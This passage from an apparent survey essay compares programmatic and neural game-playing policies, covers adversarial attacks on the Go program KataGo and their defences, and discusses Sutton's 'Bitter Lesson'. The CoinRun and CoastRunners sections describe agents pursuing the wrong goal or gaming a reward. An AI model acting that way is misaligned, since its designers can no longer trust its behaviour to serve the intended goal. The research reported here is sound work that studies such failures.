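The comparison somewhat favours people, because they always played the changed version last, after up to half an hour with the original. The researchers also chose these 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them, so the results don't show how often an arbitrary change would make a network do badly. A drop in score isn't always proof of a shortcut. A network that has only met moving cars has had no chance to learn that a stopped car is harmless, which people already know. The Pong result is more convincing evidence of a shortcut because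 the change removed one suspected cue and left the agent everything it needed.

Object-based inputs helped most when they left out the feature that had changed. New colours hardly affected agents that received lists of objects, but most changes to how a game worked still made them play worse. Delfosse and colleagues had similarly found that agents with readable, symbolic policies learned to follow the opponent's paddle in Pong. Hand-written code has similar dependencies. Codex's first Breakout program found the ball and paddle by colour, so recolouring the game could well have disabled it without affecting an object-based network.

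### Racing programs and cautious networks

In *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies*, Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis (2024) state the usual view at the time, that programmatic policies tend to generalise better because a small programming language rules out many of the policies a network could learn. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), including Lelis, re-examined the experiments behind this view and trained the networks differently.

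The first experiments used TORCS, a car-racing simulator. In 2018, Verma and colleagues trained networks to drive and then searched for short programs that imitated a trained network. A typical program in their language sets the accelerator to

3.97(0.44 − r<sub>t</sub>) + 0.01 Σ(0.44 − r) + 48.79(r<sub>t−1</sub> − r<sub>t</sub>),

where r<sub>t</sub> is the latest reading of engine speed and the sum runs over recent readings. The terms respond to the current error, to accumulated error and to the latest change, a standard design called a PID controller. If the car is off the centre line, the program lowers the target from 0.44 to 0.40. A program like this holds the engine near a set speed, so it is unlikely to end up driving flat out.

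The networks did drive flat out. They were faster than the programs on the tracks where they had trained, but crashed on new ones. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that speed was the cause, and changed one number in the reward,

βV cos θ − |V sin θ| − V|d|,

where V is the car's speed, θ the angle between the car and the track, and d the distance from the centre line. The original reward had β = 1, and the cautious one had β = 0.5. Since V multiplies every term, going faster increases the reward only while β cos θ is greater than |sin θ| + |d|. For a car on the centre line, that means an angle of less than 45° with the original reward and less than about 27° with the cautious one. For a car pointing straight ahead, the limit on d falls from 1 to 0.5.

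The table gives average lap times. Each network trained on the first track of its group of three and then drove the other two without further training.

| Track | Programs | Networks, original reward | Networks, cautious reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | Crashed after 1,608 m | 1:48, finished by 76% |
| E-Road | 1:51 | Crashed after 1,902 m | 1:54, finished by 69% |
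| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | Crashed after 1,688 m | 3:13, finished by all |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | Crashed after 3,232 m | 2:46, finished by all |

The percentages count only networks that had learned to complete the training track, which were 13 of 30 on G-Track-1 and 4 of 15 on Aalborg. Only about a third of all the training runs therefore produced a network that could finish G-Track-2, whereas all three of Verma and colleagues' programs could. A designer can discard the networks that fail on the training track, but has to train them first.

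Caution was evidently enough for many networks to generalise, but the programs probably got some of their reliability from something else, such as smoother control. On G-Track-1, the programs were only seven seconds slower than the networks that later crashed, and 16 seconds faster than the cautious ones, yet they finished the new tracks.

### A small robot on a large grid

Karel is a robot that walks around a grid, turns, and picks up or puts down markers. In 2021, Trivedi and colleagues introduced LEAPS, which searches for programs to control Karel. The programs can use loops and conditions but can check only a few facts, such as whether the square ahead is free or the robot is standing on a marker. Trivedi and colleagues found programs on grids 8 or 12 squares wide and tested them on 100 × 100 grids. Several still worked, while networks that received the whole grid as input failed completely.

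Those networks had a different problem to solve from the programs. A program that sees only the neighbouring squares can escape a maze of any size by following the right-hand wall. A network that receives the whole grid has to find such a rule among thousands of irrelevant inputs, and on a larger grid it gets inputs unlike any it trained on. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a small network the same few facts as the programs, plus the robot's last action. The network needs the last action because a staircase can look the same from a single square whether the robot is going up or down. The table gives the average return, where 1 is perfect, on the small grids and then on the large ones.

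| Task | LEAPS programs | Network, whole grid | Network, local view and last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb stairs | 1.00, then 1.00 | 1.00, then 0.00 | 1.00, then 1.00 |
| Escape a maze | 1.00, then 1.00 | 1.00, then 0.00 | 1.00, then 1.00 |
| Top off markers | 0.81, then 0.21 | 0.32, then 0.01 | 1.00, then 1.00 |
| Mark four corners | 0.45, then 0.45 | 0.29, then 0.00 | 1.00, then 1.00 |
| Harvest markers | 0.45, then 0.00 | 0.90, then 0.00 | 0.59, then 0.04 |

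The small network matched the programs on two tasks and beat them on two more, and both failed on the last. The local view alone wasn't enough. Trivedi and colleagues had also given it to an LSTM, which averaged 0.13 on the small staircase and at most 0.37 on any of the large grids. An LSTM can in principle remember its last action, but it is harder to train than a plain network that receives that action as an input.

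LEAPS is also a weak example of what programs can do. It first trains a network to turn programs into lists of numbers, then searches among those lists. Carvalho and colleagues instead searched the programs directly with hill climbing, which makes random edits to a program and keeps any that improve it. On the same tasks, hill climbing always did at least as well as LEAPS. The low scores for programs in the table may therefore reflect a poor search more than a limit of the programming language.

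### Leaving a parking space

In the parking experiment, a car has to get out from between two parked cars. The programs are *finite-state machines*, which stay in one mode until a condition is met and then switch to another. One such program drives the car forward and left until it is within 0.30 of the car in front, reverses to the right, and repeats this until the car is out. The gap between the parked cars was 12.0 to 13.5 units long in training, but only 11.0 to 12.0 in the test.

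Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 such programs and 15 networks, and gave each one 100 starting positions. The networks succeeded in 86% of the training cases and 18% of the harder ones, while the programs succeeded in 26% and 16%. The programs' success rate fell much less, but mainly because it was already low in training.

Two of the 30 programs solved all 100 test cases and none of the 15 networks did. Rajabpour and colleagues count this slightly in favour of programs, but the difference could easily be due to chance. If each network also had a one-in-fifteen probability of solving every case, there would be about a 36% chance that none of the 15 did.

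### When the task needs a queue

Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to do better than networks where the solution depends on a data structure that networks struggle to learn. Their example is SparseMaze, whose corridors are too wide for wall-following to still work. They used FunSearch, which has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the better versions. After 21 rounds it produced *breadth-first search*, a standard method that lists every square one step from the start, then those two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal. The method keeps the squares it has yet to examine in a queue and works on a maze of any size.

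The program scored a perfect 1.00 on both 20 × 20 and 100 × 100 mazes. A network with memory, trained by PPO, averaged 0.09 on the small mazes and 0.11 on the large ones, so it had hardly learned even the small ones.

This comparison has the same fault that the Karel retest corrected. The program reads the position of every wall and of the goal, and plans the whole route before the robot moves. In the task Rajabpour and colleagues describe, the robot can sense only the squares around it. Breadth-first search also appeared many times in the language model's training text. A network with the full map might still fail, since networks given the whole grid did badly on the large Karel grids, but SparseMaze doesn't test that.

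### Representation, inputs and reward

In Karel, Rajabpour and colleagues changed the network's inputs and simplified the network, and the programs' advantage disappeared. In TORCS, they changed the reward, and the programs' advantage shrank. In parking, they made no such controlled change to an existing network's inputs or reward, and neither the programs nor the networks generalised reliably.

Writing a policy as a program can still produce effects that a designer would otherwise have to arrange by hand. The parking program changes mode based on one or two measurements, while a network normally uses every input, including any that happen to correlate with success during training. A short program leaves out most inputs without a designer having to identify the distracting ones, though it may not keep the right ones.

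Rajabpour and colleagues also suspect that if the search had found programs that drove the training track faster, those programs would have crashed on new tracks. On this view, the programs it did find generalised partly because they were worse at maximising the reward. If so, programs written by AI coding agents could lose this advantage, because the agents can tune a program to one game much more thoroughly than the program searches of 2018 could.

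### A correct reward and the wrong goal

An agent can also learn to pursue the wrong thing even when the reward is exactly what the designer wanted. The best-known example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the player avoids monsters and pits to reach a coin. The game generates new levels automatically, so an agent can't memorise one layout. In the usual levels, the coin is at the far right.

In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on these levels, rewarding them only for getting the coin, and then moved the coin. The agents still jumped over the obstacles skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues called this *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent's skills carry over to a new situation but its behaviour serves a different goal.

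The training levels could not have separated the two goals. If R<sub>coin</sub> rewards an agent for getting the coin and R<sub>end</sub> rewards it for reaching the end, then

R<sub>coin</sub>(τ) = R<sub>end</sub>(τ)

for every completed training level τ. More practice on the same levels would have made the agent better at reaching the end without ever showing that the coin was the point. In the CoastRunners boat race, by contrast, anyone who watched the agent during training could see it circling for points. The CoinRun agent looks perfect until the coin moves.

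The remedy is to include levels in which the goals lead to different behaviour. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in a small share of the training levels, the failure became less common. Blüml and colleagues point out that generating varied levels had not been enough to prevent it. CoinRun's original training levels differed in many ways, but the coin was always at the end.

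A person who writes "go to the coin" avoids this problem because the rule names the goal. The advantage comes from the person's knowledge of the goal, which writing a policy as code doesn't guarantee. An automatic search for short programs, scored on the same levels, might well return "keep moving right and jump over obstacles". A language model that can read the reward's code, as in PromptPO, has a better chance of identifying the coin as the goal.

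### How to beat a superhuman Go program

Researchers have made superhuman Go programs fail even on the standard board, under the rules they trained with, by playing in a way that the programs rarely encounter. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero did.

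Their attacker was a second network that trained only to beat KataGo:

1. Freeze a copy of KataGo, so that it cannot adapt.
2. Have the attacker play games against it, and learn only from the attacker's own moves.
3. When the attacker searches ahead, use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
4. Start with an early, weak version of KataGo that does little search. Move on to stronger versions as the attacker begins to win.

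The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not look at its weights. During games, the attacker could only place stones or pass.

The first attacker exploited the way a Go game ends, which is when both players pass. Under the computer rules that KataGo used, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even if those stones are doomed. The attacker scattered a few hopeless stones in KataGo's territory and secured a small corner for itself. When KataGo passed, the attacker passed too and won, because its corner was worth more than what still counted of KataGo's territory. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

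Wang and colleagues stopped this attack with a hand-written rule that lets KataGo pass only when no further move could change the result. The patched program scored about 46% against the original, so the rule weakened it only slightly. They then trained a new attacker against the patched program.

The second attacker found a much more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker lures KataGo into surrounding one of the attacker's groups with a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until the attacker is one move from capturing it, and then loses so many stones that it loses the game.

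Researchers measure KataGo's search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. By a later estimate, 64 visits are enough for superhuman play. The ring attack, usually called the *cyclic* attack, beat the patched KataGo in all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search and in 95.7% of games when it used 4,096 visits. The attack still won 72% of games against an unpatched KataGo using ten million visits.

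The attacker beats KataGo but loses easily to amateurs, while KataGo beats even professionals, so the three form a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors. Elo ratings cannot represent this loop because they place every player on a single scale. Human experts have also learned the cyclic attack and used it without a computer's help, and it works against several other superhuman programs.

### Three attempts at a defence

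A Go teacher could explain the danger of the ring to a beginner in a few minutes, but nobody had found a dependable way to train KataGo to recognise it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training a new attacker against each.

KataGo's developer introduced the first defence in December 2022, starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from hand-written examples of the ring. That share later grew to a few tenths of a per cent. The defence worked against the known attack. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a version from May 2023 beat the original attacker in 94.1% of games even without search. It was less effective against new attackers.

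The second defence alternated training between defender and attacker for nine rounds. In each round, the defender trained until it reliably beat the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained against the improved defender. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board, with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that a local method of judging groups might fail for very large ones.

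| Defence | New attack | KataGo-style program's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, from a separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
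| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, from a separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack is the only one in the table that doesn't need a ring. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. It then needs to capture one in return, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the move, and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule and had an input marking the moves the rule forbids.

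The defences made attacks harder. After nine rounds of training, the separate attacker almost always lost once the defender searched 4,096 positions, and a defended program could nearly always beat an attack it had trained against. But the separate attacker used less than 5% as much computing as the defended program, and the attacker from the last round used 26%. Slight variations in the shape of the ring, which make little difference to a human defender, brought the weakness back.

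The transformer result makes it unlikely that convolutional networks are the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program and its copy misjudge rings in the same way, so neither is likely to build a game around capturing one. AlphaStar's league included exploiters largely to find weaknesses of this kind, and Tseng and colleagues suggest that training with a varied population might help. It would take a lot of computing, since finding new attacks in the nine-round experiment took 18 times as much as defending against them.

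Hand design has protected Go programs in other cases. A *ladder* is a zigzag chase that can cross the board, and its result may depend on a single distant stone. KataGo receives a hand-designed input showing which stones an opponent could capture this way. Wang and colleagues credit KataGo's design changes, including this input, with removing some weaknesses of earlier Go networks. The ladder input and the pass rule were both possible because people could state precisely what the program was missing. The ring is also easy to describe, but training on examples of it taught KataGo to handle those examples better than rings in general.

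*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* combines convolutional and transformer layers, and reports that this design resists the cyclic attacker better than a purely convolutional network with the same number of blocks. However, this was a test against an existing attacker, and KataGo passed the same kind of test after training on practice positions, before new attackers beat it.

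Two easily confused events in 2026 revived public interest in beating Go programs. In July, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game match against KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start (观察者网, *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*, 2026). In the deciding game, KataGo had only 20 seconds a move, while Shin had five hours. Shin avoided complicated fights, took solid territory and won that game by 11½ points. This was ordinary strong play with a handicap, so it is little evidence of hidden weaknesses in KataGo.

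In August, the former world number one Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream that people can now beat the best programs by pretending to be idiots. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that his method is to play chaotic moves, let the program follow along, and gradually wear it down. Ke said this could work even with a nine-stone handicap in the program's favour. The claim is anecdotal, but it fits the experiments, in which a player too weak to beat an amateur could defeat KataGo.

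### Where rule-based engines go wrong

Chess players were exploiting weaknesses in computer programs long before anyone trained a network to do it. One weakness was the *horizon effect*, which Hans Berliner described in the 1970s. Suppose an engine looks six moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, and finds that its trapped bishop, worth 3 points, will be captured on the sixth. If it first gives away a pawn in a way that forces a reply, those two moves delay the capture to the eighth move, beyond the end of the search. The engine compares a loss of 3 points with a loss of 1 and gives up the pawn. If it does the same on its next turn, it will have lost 5 points of material instead of 3 by the time the bishop is captured.

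Quiescence search, which follows captures past the normal limit, prevents the simplest cases of the horizon effect, but it doesn't help when a quiet move comes before the capture. Searching deeper only moves the horizon further away, and a learned evaluation used in the same kind of search has the same problem. In a discussion of *Beyond the board exploring AI robustness through Go*, one commenter suspected a horizon effect behind some of the Go attacks, because the disaster seems to come just after the network's judgement stops being useful. KataGo's developer replied that the attacks on the nine-round defender and the transformer still depended on a cyclic group.

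Closed positions were a more lasting weakness. When the pawns block one another, the right plan may take 20 moves to carry out. An engine that searches 12 moves ahead finds no clear difference between the available moves, so it relies on its formula for material, mobility and similar features. Garry Kasparov exploited this in the third game of his 2003 match against the program X3D Fritz. He locked the centre and slowly built up an attack on one side, while the program moved its pieces back and forth aimlessly.

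Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the strongest chess engine, in a fast game in 2008. He closed the position and gave up material that Rybka could not use, so Rybka's evaluation showed it well ahead. Chess allows a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and an engine avoids draws when its evaluation shows it winning. Rybka eventually broke open its own position, apparently to avoid the draw, and lost. Favouring extra material and avoiding draws when ahead are both sensible in most games, but together they led to a loss in the position Nakamura created.

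This resembles the cyclic attack in Go, since in both cases the opponent steers the game towards positions that the program misjudges. The two are hard to compare directly because Wang and colleagues used large amounts of computing power to look for weaknesses in KataGo, while chess players found weaknesses in chess engines through experience and some knowledge of how the engines worked. The chess players could explain why the trick would work before they tried it.

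Programmers knew for decades that their engines played closed positions badly, but the weakness was hard to fix because a formula that recognises a locked position doesn't give the engine a plan. Greater speed and learned evaluation have since made the old tricks far less useful to human players. Stockfish 18, which can search more than 500 million positions a second on the best hardware, is stronger than any human even on an old computer.

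## Does general learning always overtake human knowledge?

Chess programmers struggled for decades to write formulas for evaluating closed positions, and faster search and learned evaluation eventually handled most of what those formulas could not. Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that AI research keeps following this pattern, in which researchers build what they know into their systems and more general methods then overtake those systems by using more computing power. In games, learning has usually overtaken hand-tuned scoring, but this sometimes took decades, and people often still supplied the features, the search method or the training games.

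Sutton's essay is now a standard reference among people who build large language models. Karpathy (2025) reports in *Animals vs Ghosts* that they routinely ask whether an idea is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it will improve with extra computing power alone.

### Sutton's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Computing power keeps getting exponentially cheaper.
2. Search and learning keep improving as they use more of it.
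3. Knowledge that researchers build in helps at first, but the benefit levels off and eventually gets in the way.
4. In the long run, search and learning therefore overtake built-in knowledge.

Suppose hand-made knowledge lets a program reach a certain strength with a tenth of the computing power a general method needs. If the price of computing halves every 18 months, then in five years the general method will reach that strength for what the knowledge-based program costs today. But the knowledge-based program will also be ten times cheaper to run by then, so it will still be ahead. Cheaper computing favours the general method only if built-in knowledge stops giving an advantage, so the argument depends most on the third premise.

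Sutton supports this claim with examples from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition, for example, statistical methods beat programs that relied on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. He suggests that this pattern occurs because adding knowledge takes researchers' time away from general methods, and because they become attached to the approach they have invested in.

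Sutton does not say when general methods will overtake human knowledge. He writes that massively more computation arrives "over a slightly longer time than a typical research project", and that the general methods win "in the long run". He accepts that if computing power stayed constant, building in knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve. A rule-based program that wins a contest one year is therefore not a counterexample, and the thesis is hard to refute because a defender can always say that more time is needed. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*, Sutton called the lesson an observation about 70 years of history that need not hold for the next 70.

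Deep Blue's 1997 defeat of Kasparov is a weaker example than Sutton's essay suggests. Sutton credits the win to massive search, but Deep Blue also used thousands of hand-designed board patterns. Stockfish is better evidence, partly because its developers replaced their hand-written evaluation after the essay appeared, so Sutton could not have chosen the example to fit his argument.

### What AlphaZero had built in

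A year before Sutton's essay, Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, had disputed DeepMind's claim that its Go program learned from a blank slate. He wrote the abilities of any agent as

cognition = f(a, r, k, e),

where a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing things, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. In a true blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would be tiny. AlphaZero had a tree search, the rules of each game, the structure of the board, and convolutional layers, which recognise the same pattern anywhere on the board.

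DeepMind's earlier Atari network had no tree search or game rules. Marcus suspected it would have failed at Go, and inferred that AlphaZero's strength came partly from its extra structure. He also expected that a system able to play both board games and Atari games would need more built-in machinery than either program.

DeepMind tested part of this in 2019 with MuZero, which plays both kinds of game. As *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) recounts, AlphaGo's successors had already done without human games and hand-made Go features, and MuZero's search now did without the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced them with three learned functions:

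- s<sup>0</sup> = h(observations) turns what the agent has seen into a list of numbers, the hidden state.
- (r<sup>k</sup>, s<sup>k</sup>) = g(s<sup>k−1</sup>, a<sup>k</sup>) takes a hidden state and an imagined move, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
- (p<sup>k</sup>, v<sup>k</sup>) = f(s<sup>k</sup>) predicts which moves are good and how the game will turn out.

AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out the next position, list the legal moves and recognise the end of a game. MuZero's search instead runs through hidden states, which need not resemble a board. During training, the program predicts five moves ahead along a sequence it played, and adjusts all three functions so that their predictions match the actual rewards, the results of search and the eventual outcome.

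MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go, with a smaller network. On the 57 Atari games, a version limited to 200 million frames had a median human-normalised score of 7.3, compared with 2.3 for Rainbow. MuZero played both kinds of game with less built-in knowledge than AlphaZero, so Marcus was wrong about how much machinery a system would need to do both, although DeepMind still trained MuZero separately on each game.

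Other parts of his argument still held. MuZero kept the tree search, the convolutional layers and an encoding of the board, and it still received the list of legal moves for the current position. In chess, its designers also gave it the last 100 positions instead of the last eight so that it could predict draws correctly, presumably including those under the 50-move rule. When they replaced the search-based training with Q-learning in Ms. Pac-Man, the agent learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score.

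Marcus and Sutton disagree more about what counts as knowledge than about these results. Marcus classes tree search as built-in structure, while Sutton considers it one of the two general methods that can use unlimited computing power. Convolution is harder to reconcile with Sutton's position, because he writes that researchers should not build in simple ideas about space or symmetries, yet praises modern vision networks that use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances".

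### Who pays for the computing?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that learning moves human work elsewhere instead of removing it. People design the network, collect the training data and put what they want the system to learn into the labels. A network that had to learn that an object can appear anywhere in a picture would need vastly more computation. Brooks concluded that researchers should compare everything each solution requires, including human ingenuity, money and energy.

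That is a fair demand, and the game experiments seldom meet it. But people can reuse a good general design. DeepMind took most of MuZero's settings from AlphaZero and made a few changes for Atari, such as using fewer simulations per move. Dellacherie's features, by contrast, work only for Tetris. If people design a method once and apply it to 60 games, the human effort per game may be small even if the design took great skill.

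Brooks also doubted that computing would keep getting cheaper. He cited reports that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was lengthening from one year to twenty. At that rate, the tenfold gain in the earlier example would take 66 years instead of five. But Sutton's premise is about the price of computation, which can fall even when individual chips improve slowly. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he still assumed a doubling every 18 months, or about a hundredfold gain in ten years. Brooks's figure would give only a 1.4-fold gain over the same period. Sutton's number is an extrapolation, so it doesn't prove Brooks wrong, but even a much slower fall in price would only delay the outcome Sutton predicts.

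Brooks and Sutton agree that energy is important. Brooks contrasted the 2,500 watts used by a self-driving car's computers with the 20 watts used by a human brain. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reports that Sutton has left John Carmack's company Keen for a new company, Oak Lab, to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts. Khurram Javed, Oak Lab's other co-founder, acknowledges that their full goal, a system with a trillion parameters running on that much power, is impossible with current technology.

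### Learning from people or from experience

By 2025, the argument had moved to language models, which use enormous computing power to learn from text that people wrote. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argued that high-quality human data was running out and that future agents would learn mostly from what happens when they act. They also argued that an agent cannot discover a strategy that its human judges undervalue. In backgammon, for example, experts around 1990 would have marked down the opening play that TD-Gammon showed to be better.

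Silver and Sutton's main recent example was AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for proving theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by trial and error, so its experience far outgrew the human data it began with. They also concede that earlier game-playing agents never made the step from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones. For open-ended problems, they propose rewards based on measurable consequences, such as exam results for a language tutor. A person still has to choose the measurements. User feedback would correct bad choices over time, though they admit this isn't guaranteed.

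Sutton was more critical of language models in the interview with Patel. In his view, they learn what a person would say rather than what will happen. He also argued that they have no goal, so they get no feedback from the world on whether an answer was right. Patel replied that human text can be a starting point and that reinforcement learning can then supply goals, as it had for models that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics resembles planning with known rules, while the effects of actions in the physical world have to be learned. He agreed that starting with human knowledge need not be bad in principle, but said that in practice it "has always turned out to be bad", perhaps because people become locked into it.

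General learning does not always overtake human knowledge. AlphaStar started from human games, and without them it was weaker than StarCraft II's easiest built-in bots. The podcast digest StationLM quotes Patel comparing human text to fossil fuel, which cannot last forever but did not lead civilisation to a dead end.

Karpathy's reply was more sympathetic to Sutton. According to TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly bitter lesson compliant* (2025), he accepted that people shape language models at every stage and that there is no single clean algorithm that simply learns from the world. But he doubted that AlphaZero shows such an algorithm would work, because Go is a closed game with fixed rules. He also rejected animals as proof of learning from scratch. Marcus had earlier made a similar point, arguing that a baby ibex on a cliff is better off with some inborn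 ability than learning about falls by experience.

In 2026, Sutton called language models both a positive and a negative example of his lesson. They showed how much a method could gain from computing power, but he expected their dependence on human text to limit them later. He also rejected *synthetic data*, which programs generate for training, because any simulated world is tiny compared with the real one. His interviewer, Sonya Huang, pointed out that several self-driving companies train mainly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers have to build each simulation and fix it whenever it differs from the road, and that an agent should learn its own. MuZero already learns its own model of a game, but that model predicts only one move at a time. Oak Lab wants agents to form larger concepts, such as flying from one city to another.

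### How the thesis fares in games

| Game | What general methods achieved | What people still supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers | Learned weights matched five years of hand tuning | Features |
| Backgammon | Self-play matched a network trained on expert games | Features that made the program stronger |
| Chess | A learned evaluation replaced Stockfish's hand-written one | Most of the search rules |
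| Go | AlphaGo Zero beat a version that had learned from human games | The rules and the tree search |
| Tetris | Optimised weights beat hand-set ones | The features in the record program |
| Dota 2 | A trained network beat the world champions | A reward with 21 terms |
| StarCraft II | A trained network reached Grandmaster | 971,000 human games |
| NetHack | A language-model agent finished the game | Text for training, and the game's source code |

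These results support three claims to different degrees, though people often treat the three as one. The board games support the claim that *learning wins eventually*, because general methods replaced one hand-made part after another. Tetris is the most persistent exception, since Dellacherie's features from 2003 were still in use in 2026. But the Tetris experiments used far less computing power than AlphaGo Zero did. Tetris therefore shows that hand-made features can stay useful for decades when nobody devotes that much computing power to learning a replacement.

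Learning doesn't always win at a fixed budget, and Sutton doesn't claim that it does. AutoAscend easily beat the networks that competed with it at NetHack. In Weng's Atari experiment, programs that Codex wrote were ahead of PPO after a million steps but behind after ten million. Sutton describes the same pattern, but over years of cheaper computing rather than over increasing amounts of experience.

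The evidence is weakest for the claim that human knowledge is harmful. KnightCap's rating peaked slightly higher when it started from hand-coded weights, and Stockfish's first networks learned from scores that its hand-written evaluation had helped to produce. DeepMind's Go network that learned only from human games played worse than the self-taught one, which shows the limits of imitation alone but doesn't test whether human games make a bad starting point. Sutton's explanation is about researchers' habits, which game scores can't measure directly. Stockfish's developers don't fit it well, since they had refined their evaluation for years and still adopted a new type of network within about two years of its invention in shogi. Fishtest probably helped, because it quickly showed them which version won.

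Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, separates a "hard" reading of Sutton, that scale is all anyone needs, from a "soft" one, that methods based on computation have historically beaten those based on human knowledge. The games support the soft reading but not the hard one, because designers of the strongest systems kept choosing features, search methods and opponents.

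### Whose side are AI-written rules on?

Rogers also asks whose knowledge a language model contains, and the answer affects whether the programs that coding agents write support Sutton's view. On one reading they do, because a general learning method produced the language model, and the agent then improves its program by trying changes and keeping what works. Silver and Sutton define reinforcement learning broadly enough to include this process, since they allow an agent to adapt "by any means", including through feedback in its context. If Weng is right that coding agents make rules easy to maintain, one reason hand-written programs used to stop improving no longer applies.

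Patel suggested to Sutton that it might make sense to have AI researchers write hand-crafted solutions. He argued that such solutions scale badly because human researchers are scarce, whereas the number of AI researchers would grow as fast as computing power. Sutton wasn't persuaded. He said AlphaZero had improved on AlphaGo by learning from experience without human knowledge, and asked why an agent should bring in another agent's expertise.

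His answer suggests the opposite reading. Codex's geometry for Breakout and the SparseMaze program's search method both came from people. On this view, the model is a very efficient way of building in human discoveries, and its programs' performance should eventually level off, as that of earlier programs did. Sutton and Javed also say that a language model stops learning once its weights are fixed, regardless of what is in its context. This is hard to reconcile with the definition in Sutton's paper with Silver, and a coding agent that fixes a program after observing its losses has clearly adapted to experience in some sense.

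The first reading fits how the programs are written, and the second fits much of what the finished programs contain. Sutton's thesis would have more support if the programs kept improving as developers spent more computing power on writing them. So far, there is little evidence that they do. Giving GLM-5.3 three times as many tests in AAArena improved its rank in only two of four games.
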